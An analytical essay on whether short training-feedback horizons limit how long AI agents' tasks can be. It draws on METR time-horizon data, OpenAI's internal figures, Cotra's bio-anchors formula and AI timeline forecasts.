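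A controlled experiment could test whether short training feedback limits the length of tasks agents complete. Researchers would give several copies of one model the same amount of further training, some on short episodes and others on long ones. They would then test all the copies on the same kinds of task at many lengths, with the same token limit. If short episodes improved results on hour-long tasks but not on day-long ones, while long episodes improved both, that would be good evidence that short feedback sets a limit. The multiplication and website experiments described earlier came closest to this design, but their tasks were far shorter than a day's work.

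## How agents do on tasks whose feedback is slow or unclear

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from comparing how agents do on different kinds of work. If a lack of training feedback holds agents back, they should do worse on tasks where developers can't easily provide it than on software tasks that take people just as long. The data roughly fits this pattern, but feedback is seldom the only difference between the tasks.

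### Tests that can double as training

METR uses programs to score each attempt because six runs at each of 228 tasks produce nearly 1,400 attempts per model, far too many for experts to grade carefully by hand. But a program that scores a test can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as Thomas Kwa pointed out in the list of misreadings that METR published in January 2026. Developers train their models heavily on automatically graded tasks. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would therefore have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own, which Kwa considers hard.

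Training on similar tasks can help a model with METR's tasks even if it has never seen them. The newsletter Understanding AI describes METR's tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Measured time horizons therefore come mostly from work that is easy to check, and they may overstate the length of the tasks that models can complete in other kinds of work.

The AppWorld training run described earlier used 259,200 attempts. If an expert had spent half an hour judging each one, the judging would have taken about 65 years of full-time work.

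H can be long even when feedback takes almost no resources to produce, as when a program checks only the finished result of a long task. Conversely, an expert might need a day to judge a research idea that the model wrote down in a few subjective minutes, but that day adds nothing to H, just as the two-year wait in the loan example didn't. An agent could therefore do badly on work that needs expert judgment even if H for that work is short.

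The choice of tasks can also bias the results. Kwa says METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. METR tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but Kwa accepts that some bias may remain in favor of either. Kwa and colleagues point out that some other benchmarks keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which makes models look worse compared with people.

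### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the problem is novel, and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on both, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

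This is some evidence that progress on tidy tasks carries over to messier ones. If agents had improved mainly by practising tidy tasks, and that practice had helped only with tidy tasks, they should have improved more slowly on the messier ones. But the data ends in early 2025, when reinforcement learning on whole tasks was still fairly new. Even the messiest tasks had a scoring program, so developers could have trained models on similar tasks.

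Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and noticed that agents still struggled in environments "without clear feedback loops" or where they had to seek out relevant information. Feedback here means what the agent can see while it works, such as the output of a failing test. A developer might have a program that scores a task perfectly even though the agent sees no such feedback while working on it. Agents' trouble with these tasks is therefore not direct evidence about training feedback.

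### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that no program can score on its own. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, models had to design new AI evaluations for one of these tasks, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful.

The same summary says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. These statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's bar is lower than the standard its staff would require to use a design. In any case, models improved within a year at a task with no automatic score. They may have carried over skills from coding and mathematics, or developers may have trained them on expert ratings of similar work.

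Researchers find out whether an evaluation is useful by running it and seeing whether they learn anything from it, which may take months. Staff can rate the evaluation much sooner, but their ratings are only opinions about how useful it will be. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would get faster but less reliable feedback.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used the dataset from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which METR (2026) had used in September as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which also used the dataset, it contains 287 argumentative positions and 763 critiques of them, all written by people. A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on overall quality and six other criteria,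 including centrality, strength, correctness and clarity.

The model reads a position and a critique and gives its own seven marks. Its error is a weighted average of the differences between its marks and the human rater's, with half the weight on overall quality. For example, if the rater gives a critique 0.4 overall and the model gives it 0.8 but matches the rater on the other marks, the error is 0.2.

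Feedback on this task is quick once the human marks exist, because a program can calculate the error instantly. A developer could use that error as a training reward, which is Kwa's selection problem again. But people have to produce the marks, and 763 critiques are far fewer than the 259,200 attempts in the AppWorld run. The marks are also one person's judgment, so a model that disagrees with the rater gets a worse score, even though it may have noticed something the rater missed. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a program that doesn't run.

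Other research gives clear results, but each attempt is expensive. METR's September tests of Opus 5.5 included Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Training time is an exact measure of success, but an agent with a limited budget can't try hundreds of ideas and keep whichever works, so it has to judge in advance which ideas are worth testing. Training a model to make such choices would also be expensive, because each practice attempt would involve training other models.

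The November results are a welcome check on METR's main trend, but they aren't yet enough to establish a trend of their own. Faisal reports that there are only a few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

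OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November, reports how AI agents did on tasks that the company's researchers gave them during real work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes this second kind of task as complex inference coding.

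In an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true, because an agent may finish some well-defined tasks that take days and still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks it gets in practice.

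Easy feedback doesn't explain the difference between 79% and 25% well. A program can check whether serving code gives the right output and measure how fast it runs. Someone monitoring a training run may have to decide whether an odd-looking curve matters, and that judgment is harder to grade automatically. If automatic scoring were the main factor, one might expect agents to do better at serving code than at monitoring training runs.

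The gap could have other causes. Serving code has to work with a large existing system, and a small mistake could affect many users, so researchers may accept it only if it is nearly perfect. Monitoring may consist mostly of routine checks. The tasks may also differ in length, since people can check on a training run in a few minutes.

### How far workplace horizons fall below benchmark ones

The ratios of 33 and 41 given earlier, from Naam, compare internal and extrapolated horizons for the same models at 80% success. Naam also gives much larger ratios. One extrapolation puts the T80 of the leading models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies a T80 of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, though Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are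 also more than 110 times the companies' internal ones.

The 26.7-hour figure looks too high. METR's update reportedly found that leading models can complete tasks that take people about a working week. If that means a T50 of 40 hours, and T80 is four to six times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, T80 is about 7 to 10 hours. This is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's smaller ratios are more believable.

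Even the ratio of 33 may compare two different kinds of human time. METR times people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems well. Kwa notes that employees of the leading AI companies would be faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, a 12-minute task there might take an outsider one to three and a half hours, based on the gap that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers. The ratio would then shrink from 33 to between 2 and 7.

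The standard of success may differ too. METR's agents succeed by satisfying a scoring program, which may miss faults that a colleague would insist on fixing. OpenAI's figure counts tasks that agents completed unaided, so it presumably excludes work that needed only a quick correction.

Critics of Naam also raised the problem of impossible tasks. At work, people sometimes give an agent a task that it has no chance of finishing, perhaps because it lacks permission to open a file or because the request rests on a mistake. The table shows what would happen to the GPT-5 horizons used earlier if some share of METR's tasks were impossible, whatever their length:

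| Share of impossible tasks | T50 | T80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10% | 1 hour 44 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15% | 1 hour 28 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 1 hour 13 minutes | None |

The agent is equally good at the possible tasks in every row, but its T80 collapses.

OpenAI's figures resemble the 10% row in the ratio of T50 to T80. If 46% is the success rate at just under three hours, and 80% is the rate at 12 to 16 minutes, METR's formula gives a T50 of a little over two hours, which is 8 to 11 times T80. With 10% of tasks impossible, GPT-5's T50 would be about 10 times its T80. A mixture of very easy and very hard tasks would also flatten the curve, so the similarity doesn't prove that a tenth of OpenAI's tasks are impossible. Still, the gap between OpenAI's internal horizon and a working week looks larger at the 80% threshold than at 50%, where a working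 week is only about 18 times the horizon.

Horizons of 9 to 16 minutes may also be unusually sensitive to small changes, because Nguyen and Fithian found that in this range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. If the same is true of work inside OpenAI, a slight improvement could raise a T80 from 12 minutes to 30 and cut Naam's ratio from 33 to 13.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to assess. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests rapid growth at 50%. If the success curve kept the same slope, T50 grew five- or sixfold in the seven months from March, doubling about every three months, slightly faster than METR's latest trend. Much of the growth may have come before June, or the curve may have become flatter. OpenAI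 also wrote in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks, which would hide some of the progress.

Naam is right that METR's horizons are a poor guide to what someone can safely hand over to an agent at work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. But most of the 33-fold gap could come from differences in whose time is counted and which tasks are possible, in which case a lack of training feedback would explain little of it.

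### Failures with other causes

Some of the largest gaps in time horizon between fields have little to do with how easy it is to check success. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer through images of its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models process images poorly. A program can often check whether an agent has filled in a web form correctly, so a developer could give feedback on this work if the agent's vision were good enough for it to learn from that feedback. Kwa also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making real coffee at only about two minutes, although it is easy to check whether the coffee has been made.

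An agent's performance depends on context even when the work and the scoring stay the same. A maintainer is faster than a contractor largely because of knowledge that nobody has written down, and an agent starts without that knowledge. METR's tasks avoid this problem by being self-contained. They also involve no conversation with a human, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. Even an agent that had practised many long tasks might therefore fail at such a project because nobody told it what the team had already decided.

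OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of 1,400 freelance programming jobs with real payments totaling more than $1 million. Kwa still doesn't know why, since higher-paid jobs should usually take longer and agents should therefore fail at them more often.

Better evidence for the role of training feedback would come from tasks that a program can score but that developers haven't trained models on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a case close to this. Progress sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers have used reinforcement learning heavily, but not on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models have to solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working without tools.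 But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed an acceleration.

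## What completed task length can and cannot show about training feedback

Comparing different kinds of work doesn't clearly show how much a lack of training feedback holds agents back. Another approach is to infer something about H from the length of the tasks an AI completes. Cotra did this for GPT-3 in 2020, and Scott Alexander did it in 2026 for the agents METR had tested. Cotra's inference is weak, but she claims little for it. Alexander's inference fails, although METR's results support a different conclusion about H.

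### Cotra's footnote on GPT-3

The footnote comes from Cotra's discussion of meta-learning, in which training produces a model that itself learns quickly. She had written that nobody had yet clearly shown a model learning something that takes a person several minutes to learn, such as a new video game. GPT-3 looked like a possible exception because it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. She didn't count it because a person given only a description could do most of the tasks that GPT-3 did well. These tasks also took a person less than a minute, which she called "consistent with" a short H.

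GPT-3 may have managed only short tasks because its training-feedback horizon (H) was short, or because the model was too small to do longer ones. Cotra gives both explanations for the limited success of meta-learning, and the length of the tasks GPT-3 completed can't show which is right.

Later models suggest that size mattered a great deal. GPT-2 and GPT-4 both learned mainly by predicting the next token, yet METR's estimate of T50 is more than a hundred times higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-2. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on people's ratings of its answers.

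The footnote also combines how long a task takes with whether a person has to learn something new to do it. Cotra expected a long H mainly because a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently. But METR times people who already know the field. An agent could reach a T50 of several days on such tasks without learning an unfamiliar field, so a long T50 is only weak evidence against her case for a long H.

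### Alexander's case against the "seconds" anchor

In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective on Cotra's report, Alexander treats H as a planning horizon. He writes that AI has to imitate the brain's capacity for long-term planning, and that Cotra therefore calculated how much computation AGI would need if it had to plan over seconds, weeks or years. He concludes from METR's results that "the 'seconds' anchor is ruled out". That anchor is Cotra's estimate for her short range of H.

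Alexander makes the argument in two sentences. Written out in full, it seems to be:

1. If the "seconds" anchor is right, AGI needs a horizon of only seconds.
2. Existing AIs already have horizons longer than that. They can do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours.
3. Existing AIs are not AGI.
4. Therefore AGI needs a horizon longer than seconds, and the anchor is wrong.

The argument uses "horizon" to mean H in the first step and task length in the second. The conclusion would follow if Cotra had claimed that any AI able to do tasks of a few seconds is AGI, but she didn't. Her short anchor is the hypothesis that a developer could train a transformative model with feedback every few seconds or minutes, using about 10³¹ FLOP. The hypothesis doesn't limit the length of the tasks the model could do after training. To refute it, someone would have to train a model in roughly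 this way, with roughly this much computation, and find that it wasn't transformative.

The claim about tasks that take people seconds is also too broad, though the argument would fail even if the claim were exactly right. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay written when the best T50 was about an hour, cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded at about 73% of them, and the best AI systems at slightly more than 40%. Yet AI at the time could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

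Alexander can be read more charitably. Cotra writes that her short and medium anchors assume either that a model can transform the economy without being able to plan far ahead, or that developers can teach it to plan far ahead without giving it many long episodes to practise on. Alexander's evidence counts against the idea that competence at very short tasks is enough, because AIs have had a good deal of that competence for years without speeding up economic growth tenfold. If this idea is what he means by the "seconds" anchor, he is mostly right.

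Models may be able to learn long tasks from short feedback, and METR's results make this more plausible. Agents with a T50 of several hours got the great majority of their training signals from single tokens. The evidence that Alexander uses against the short anchor may therefore support it.

Alexander also doubts that AGI will require a horizon of years. He argues that most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and suggests that the average AI lab employee may not stay more than a year. If so, a series of people who each stay for a few months can do valuable work. This is a reasonable argument about the length of task an AI has to handle, although people who leave a company also leave documents and colleagues behind. But it has little bearing on H, because Cotra based the case for an H of years on how evolution produced good learners, and the employees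 who leave after a few months all have brains that evolved this way. The point about splitting projects is more relevant, since a developer can grade part of a project sooner than the whole.

He then cites a guess by the AI Futures Project that AIs will need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they can seriously speed up their own improvement. He infers from this that all three of Cotra's values for the horizon were wrong by at least a factor of ten. The inference again compares task lengths with values of H. Even if that comparison were valid, a few weeks to a few months would fall inside Cotra's long range, which starts at 1.7 weeks.

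Alexander thinks none of this matters much, partly because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects by comparing this to the forecast of an economist whose central estimate is 2.5% growth, but who also gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to the arrival of helpful aliens. These extremes might cancel out too, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast. Cotra's short anchor needs to be judged on evidence about training, whatever one thinks of the others.

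### How close training runs have come to the short anchor

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and projects about 2 × 10²⁸ for 2028. The short anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP is 20,000 times the figure for Grok 4 and nearly 8,000 times the estimate for 2026.

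Those ratios exaggerate the gap, because Cotra's figure assumes the algorithms of 2020. Alexander cites an estimate that better algorithms have made each FLOP about three times as effective every year. Over six years that is a factor of about 730. The table applies it to the three runs:

| Training run | FLOP | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms | Compared with 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | about 1/80 |
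| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁹ | about 1/11 |
| Largest models of 2028 (forecast) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10³² | 13 times as much |

When Alexander wrote in February 2026, nobody had yet tried what the short anchor describes, but someone may soon. If the forecast and the adjustment are right, the largest training runs of 2028 will be well past the median. If those models weren't transformative, that would be real evidence against the short anchor.

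It wouldn't be decisive, because 10³¹ is only the middle of a very wide range. The adjustment might also be too generous. Cotra suspected that algorithms would improve more slowly for a transformative task than for existing benchmarks, since researchers can't directly reduce the computation needed to train a model that nobody has trained yet. Without the adjustment, the 2028 run would be 500 times too small. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* also predicts that developers will have too little training data by then, which would make some of the extra computation less useful.

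Cotra used this kind of evidence in 2020. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute, or even a few hundred times as much, were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have built one. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. This removed about 10% of the probability from the short anchor. Training runs now use around 10²⁷ FLOP, so the same argument should remove more than 10%, but far from all of it.

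Cotra made a similar argument against the idea that the number of parameters to train could be as small as the number of bytes in the genome. If it could, a model that learned video games as quickly as a person would have cost only $2 million to $3 million. Researchers had tried to build such learners and failed, which she took as substantial evidence against the idea. In both cases, she compares what an AI can do with how much computation went into it. Alexander's argument leaves out the computation, and without it, task length is very weak evidence about H.

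### Running the formula backwards

Cotra's formula takes a value of H and gives the computation needed for training. If the computation is known, the same formula gives H:

**H = Training FLOP / (F × K × P^α)**

Take an imaginary model with a trillion parameters (P = 10¹²), trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and a subjective second is about 3.2 tokens. With Cotra's values for K and α, the working is:

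- F, the computation per subjective second: 2 × 10¹² × 3.2 = 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP
- K × P^α, the number of samples: 1,700 × (10¹²)^0.8 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹²
- H: 10²⁶ / (6.4 × 10¹² × 6.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 subjective seconds

An agent built on a model like this may well complete tasks that take people hours. If training it had required an H as long as those tasks, the formula would give 7.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP for an H of 4.8 hours, METR's original estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's T50. That is 1,500 times the computation used for Grok 4. Cotra guessed in 2026 that by the end of the year agents would have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on the kind of software task METR uses. An H of 100 hours would require 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 12,000 times the estimate for the largest models of 2026.

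Nobody has trained a model with close to that much computation. If the formula is roughly right, developers have trained agents to complete long tasks using an average H far shorter than the tasks. This is the valid inference from task length to H, and it requires knowing roughly how much computation the training took.

It also limits how much of the training could have had slow feedback. If the average is 2.3 seconds, at most about one sample in 1,600 can be an hour long. That still allows more than four billion hour-long samples, so the long episodes could have been very important.

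### How far to trust the two seconds

The figure of 2.3 seconds is only illustrative, and several assumptions could change it.

Cotra took the scaling constants K and α from models that existed by 2020. GPT-3 can be used to check them because it got feedback at every token, so its H should be one token. It has 175 billion parameters, for which the formula gives about 1.7 trillion samples, but OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Solving for H from that number gives about a fifth of a token, which is impossible if taken literally and nearly six times too short. An error of that size in either direction would matter little here, because 4.8 hours is 7,500 times as long as 2.3 seconds.

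The calculation also leaves out the backward pass, the stage of training that computes how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model on the same data. Including it triples the computation per token and reduces H to about 0.8 seconds, or two and a half tokens.

The number of parameters makes a much larger difference because it affects both the computation per second and the number of samples. With a tenth as many parameters and the same total computation, H would be 63 times as long, or nearly two and a half minutes. Developers rarely publish parameter counts. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and if the imaginary model used an eighth of them, H would be about 18 seconds. All of these values are far shorter than tasks that take hours.

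A more basic limitation is that the two-second estimate is for the training that produced today's agents, which aren't transformative. A transformative model might need abilities they lack. If those include learning a new field or making good judgments about research over several months, training them may require long feedback horizons. Developers would naturally first reach the abilities that take the least compute to train. The backward calculation therefore counts against the idea that H must match task length, but Cotra's medium and long anchors could still be right about transformative AI.

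The calculation also treats all the training as a single problem with a single H, the simplification that *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* criticised.

### Evidence that would change estimates of H

It would help to know how much of a model's training had fast feedback and how much had slow feedback. As in the debugging example, the average alone can hide this. If two-thirds of the training tokens came from 100,000-token episodes with one verdict each, and the rest had feedback at every token, the average H would be only three tokens.

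Outsiders know very little about the mix. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* includes an estimate for GPT-5, written by the AI model Claude, in which reinforcement learning used between 10% and 200% as much computation as the earlier training. That range is too wide to be much use, and it doesn't show how long the episodes were. The most informative figure would be the number of long episodes a model needs to get good at long tasks. Cotra notes that H is at least the long horizon multiplied by the fraction of samples that must have it. If 1% of the samples had to last a subjective year, H would be at least 3.7 days. Evidence that developers need only a tiny and stable number of long episodes would point to a short H.

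T50 and training computation have grown at similar rates, but this is probably a coincidence and doesn't show that H has risen in step with T50. METR says that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its first paper on them, or about elevenfold a year. Alexander gives a rate of 10.7-fold a year for training computation, adjusted for better algorithms. Although the formula makes computation proportional to H, more computation should improve agents whatever H is, and T50 had grown only about threefold a year before 2024.

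A comparison between models of the same size, trained with the same algorithms, would be more useful. If H had to rise in proportion to T50, each doubling of T50 would require about twice as much total training computation. If 10% more computation were enough to double T50, H could hardly be rising with T50. Published figures don't allow this comparison. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final training run in the comparison in its title, and estimates that OpenAI probably used more computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

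Researchers could also test agents on tasks longer than any episode in their training. Both lengths have to be measured in the agent's tokens, because an episode has no fixed length in human working hours. If the longest training episode was 100,000 tokens, the test could be a task that takes the agent a million. Steady performance beyond the training limit would suggest that skills learned from shorter feedback carry over to longer tasks. If performance dropped sharply just past the limit, that would suggest that agents need practice at the full length, unless they had run out of memory for earlier steps. An agent might get past the limit by writing notes and dividing the work into shorter stages, which would still count as success because it would have done a long task without long feedback. Outsiders could run this test only if developers published the lengths of their training episodes.

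Trying to build the learner in Cotra's video-game example would test her reason for expecting a long H more directly than measuring T50 does. Assuming an H of one hour, she estimated that training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was a lot in 2020 but is about a twentieth of the computation used for Grok 4. If a developer could produce such a learner with much less computation, or without any training on hour-long episodes, H for this kind of learning would probably be well under an hour. If a serious attempt with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP failed, H might be longer than Cotra assumed, but the model might also be too small.

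## How the two horizons are used and confused in timeline forecasts

Until someone runs tests like these, forecasters have no good measurement of H. They can assume a value for H and estimate when a company could afford to train a transformative model, as Cotra did. Or they can extrapolate T50, which doesn't require a value for H, until it reaches a length that seems long enough to matter.

If growth is steady, the two calculations look alike:

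**Compute forecast: years left = log(FLOP needed / FLOP now) / log(yearly growth in compute)**

**Trend forecast: years left = log(threshold / T50 now) / log(yearly growth in T50)**

Growth here means a multiple, such as 3 for something that triples every year. H affects only the FLOP needed. The threshold is an amount of human working time, and the forecaster has to judge how much is enough.

Kwa and colleagues give a forecast based on the trend in T50, which had been doubling every 218 days and was 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1. At that rate, T50 would reach 167 hours after eight doublings, in 2029, 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be only 0.6 years later if o1's true T50 were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

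A twofold error in H also changes the forecast date only slightly. If computation adjusted for better algorithms grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Alexander cites, doubling H delays the date by three and a half months. But H is far more uncertain than T50, because Cotra's plausible values for H differ by a factor of a billion.

### How long is long enough?

Kwa and colleagues set their threshold at one month, which they count as 167 working hours. They chose it partly because of Ngo's account of 1-month AGI and partly because new employees begin to finish their training and become useful after roughly a month. An agent with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn a company's ways as a new employee does. The second reason is sensible, but METR designed its tasks to need very little knowledge of how a particular company works, so an agent could reach one month on them without being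 able to learn a job.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project considered a harder milestone, an AI that codes at least as well as the best humans. One of its experts guessed that this would require a time horizon of six weeks, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two working years). The ends of that interval are eight doublings apart, or nearly five years of growth at METR's original rate.

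Eli Lifland, the group's own forecaster, gave an interval that extended to 1,200 years because he was unsure how well METR's tests represent real work. He thought an AI might need a 1,200-year horizon on METR's scale to have a horizon of a few months in practice.

Horizons this long may not have a clear meaning. In METR's list of misreadings, Kwa asks what an AI with a three-year horizon could do. It might be able to replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or to do the whole job unsupervised. None of METR's tasks involve a manager, so there is no right answer.

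A distant threshold also makes the forecast depend on the shape of future growth. The AI Futures Project expects an AI to need more new skills to extend its time horizon from one second to one day than from one year to 100,000 years, although both are roughly 100,000-fold increases. Once an AI can plan, take notes and divide up its work, it might need few additional skills for much longer projects. Kwa and colleagues add that an AGI able to do every task that human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, so if anyone builds one, T50 must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

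The table shows how much this could matter. All three scenarios start from a T50 of 40 hours and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months, roughly the latest reported figures. Depending on the scenario, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Threshold | Doublings get faster | Constant doubling time | Doublings get slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 7.0 months | 7.4 months | 7.8 months |
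| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 1,200 working years | 29 months | 57 months | 127 months |
| Infinite | 36 months | Never | Never |

The shape of growth hardly affects when agents would reach METR's threshold of one month, which is around the middle of 2027, but it changes the wait for Lifland's 1,200 years from two and a half years to more than ten. Kwa gives a real example of the same problem from the AI Futures Project's later model, which has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of an "automated coder" between 2028 and 2050. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kwa notes that there is little data for setting the parameter.

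In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold, cutting the T80 he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. His median date for an automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so faster growth probably mattered more than the new threshold.

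### The move away from T50

By August 2026 the group was dissatisfied with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added that people strongly disagree about how far growth will outpace an exponential.

Their model had legitimately used T50 to estimate a compute requirement. It related agents' measured time horizons to effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, and extended that relationship to the threshold. This gives the amount of computation at which an automated coder should appear, without any assumption about H. The forecast uses T50 for the same purpose as H, but does not enter it into Cotra's formula.

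The AI Futures Project now prefers to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. This endpoint is easier to define than one based on a time horizon, but the starting point is harder to measure because estimates of it rely partly on employees' own impressions.

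The group's latest forecast is earlier still. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman, roughly, when a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations use measures such as research judgment, employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. None of these requires a T50 threshold or a value of H.

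METR's investigation of Anthropic did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which had a probability of less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

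The 80% is a guess, and METR stressed how uncertain it was. But it fits a 2025 prediction by Kwa and colleagues that AI would probably take over a substantial part of AI research once T50 reached tens of hours. T50 may therefore be more useful for predicting when growth will speed up than as a trend to extrapolate at a fixed rate.

### What happens if a month goes in as H

Someone who has read that AI needs a one-month horizon might open Cotra's report, find a term called "horizon length", and enter 167 hours. The formula will accept this, because H is also a length of time. With her central values for the size and speed of the model, the results are:

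| Value entered as H | Training FLOP | Delay at 10.7-fold growth a year | Delay at 3.6-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | – | – |
| 1 hour | 2.3 × 10³⁴ | 3.5 years | 6.4 years |
| 40 hours | 9.4 × 10³⁵ | 5.0 years | 9.3 years |
| 167 hours | 3.9 × 10³⁶ | 5.6 years | 10.4 years |
| 2,000 hours | 4.7 × 10³⁷ | 6.7 years | 12.3 years |

Entering METR's threshold as H, instead of one second, multiplies the compute needed for training by about 600,000 and delays the forecast by five and a half to ten and a half years. The longer delay assumes the slower growth rate, which Alexander says Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built on her work, had expected.

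No evidence supports the delay. METR chose 167 hours because of what a person can do in a month, and the debugging example showed that the human time for a task doesn't determine H. A forecaster can assume that training requires month-long jobs with one verdict each, but has to argue for that assumption separately.

The word "month" can cause a further error. A month of human work is 167 hours, or about one week of continuous subjective time, which falls in Cotra's medium range. Someone who entered a calendar month of 30 days instead would be in her long range and would add another seven months to the delay, even at the faster growth rate.

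Entering the latest T50 as H would be worse than entering a fixed threshold. The best T50 was about an hour in February 2025 and had reportedly reached a working week, or 40 hours, by November 2026. Raising H from one hour to 40 would push the forecast back by 1.6 years, although less than two years had passed. Improvements in AI would therefore delay the predicted date almost as fast as time passed.

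### Does the choice of H matter?

In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander rules out the "seconds" anchor but argues that the choice of horizon made very little difference to Cotra's forecast. Her high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the middle one "barely" changes the result. He also thinks the differences between the horizons are small compared with the roughly twelve orders of magnitude of computation that the forecast covers. In his view, the real error was Cotra's estimate that algorithmic progress would make computation about 30% more effective each year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

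A rough calculation shows where he is right. It starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes constant growth until the effective computation reaches Cotra's median for each range of H:

| Range of H | Median FLOP | Date at 3.6-fold growth a year | Date at 10.7-fold growth a year |
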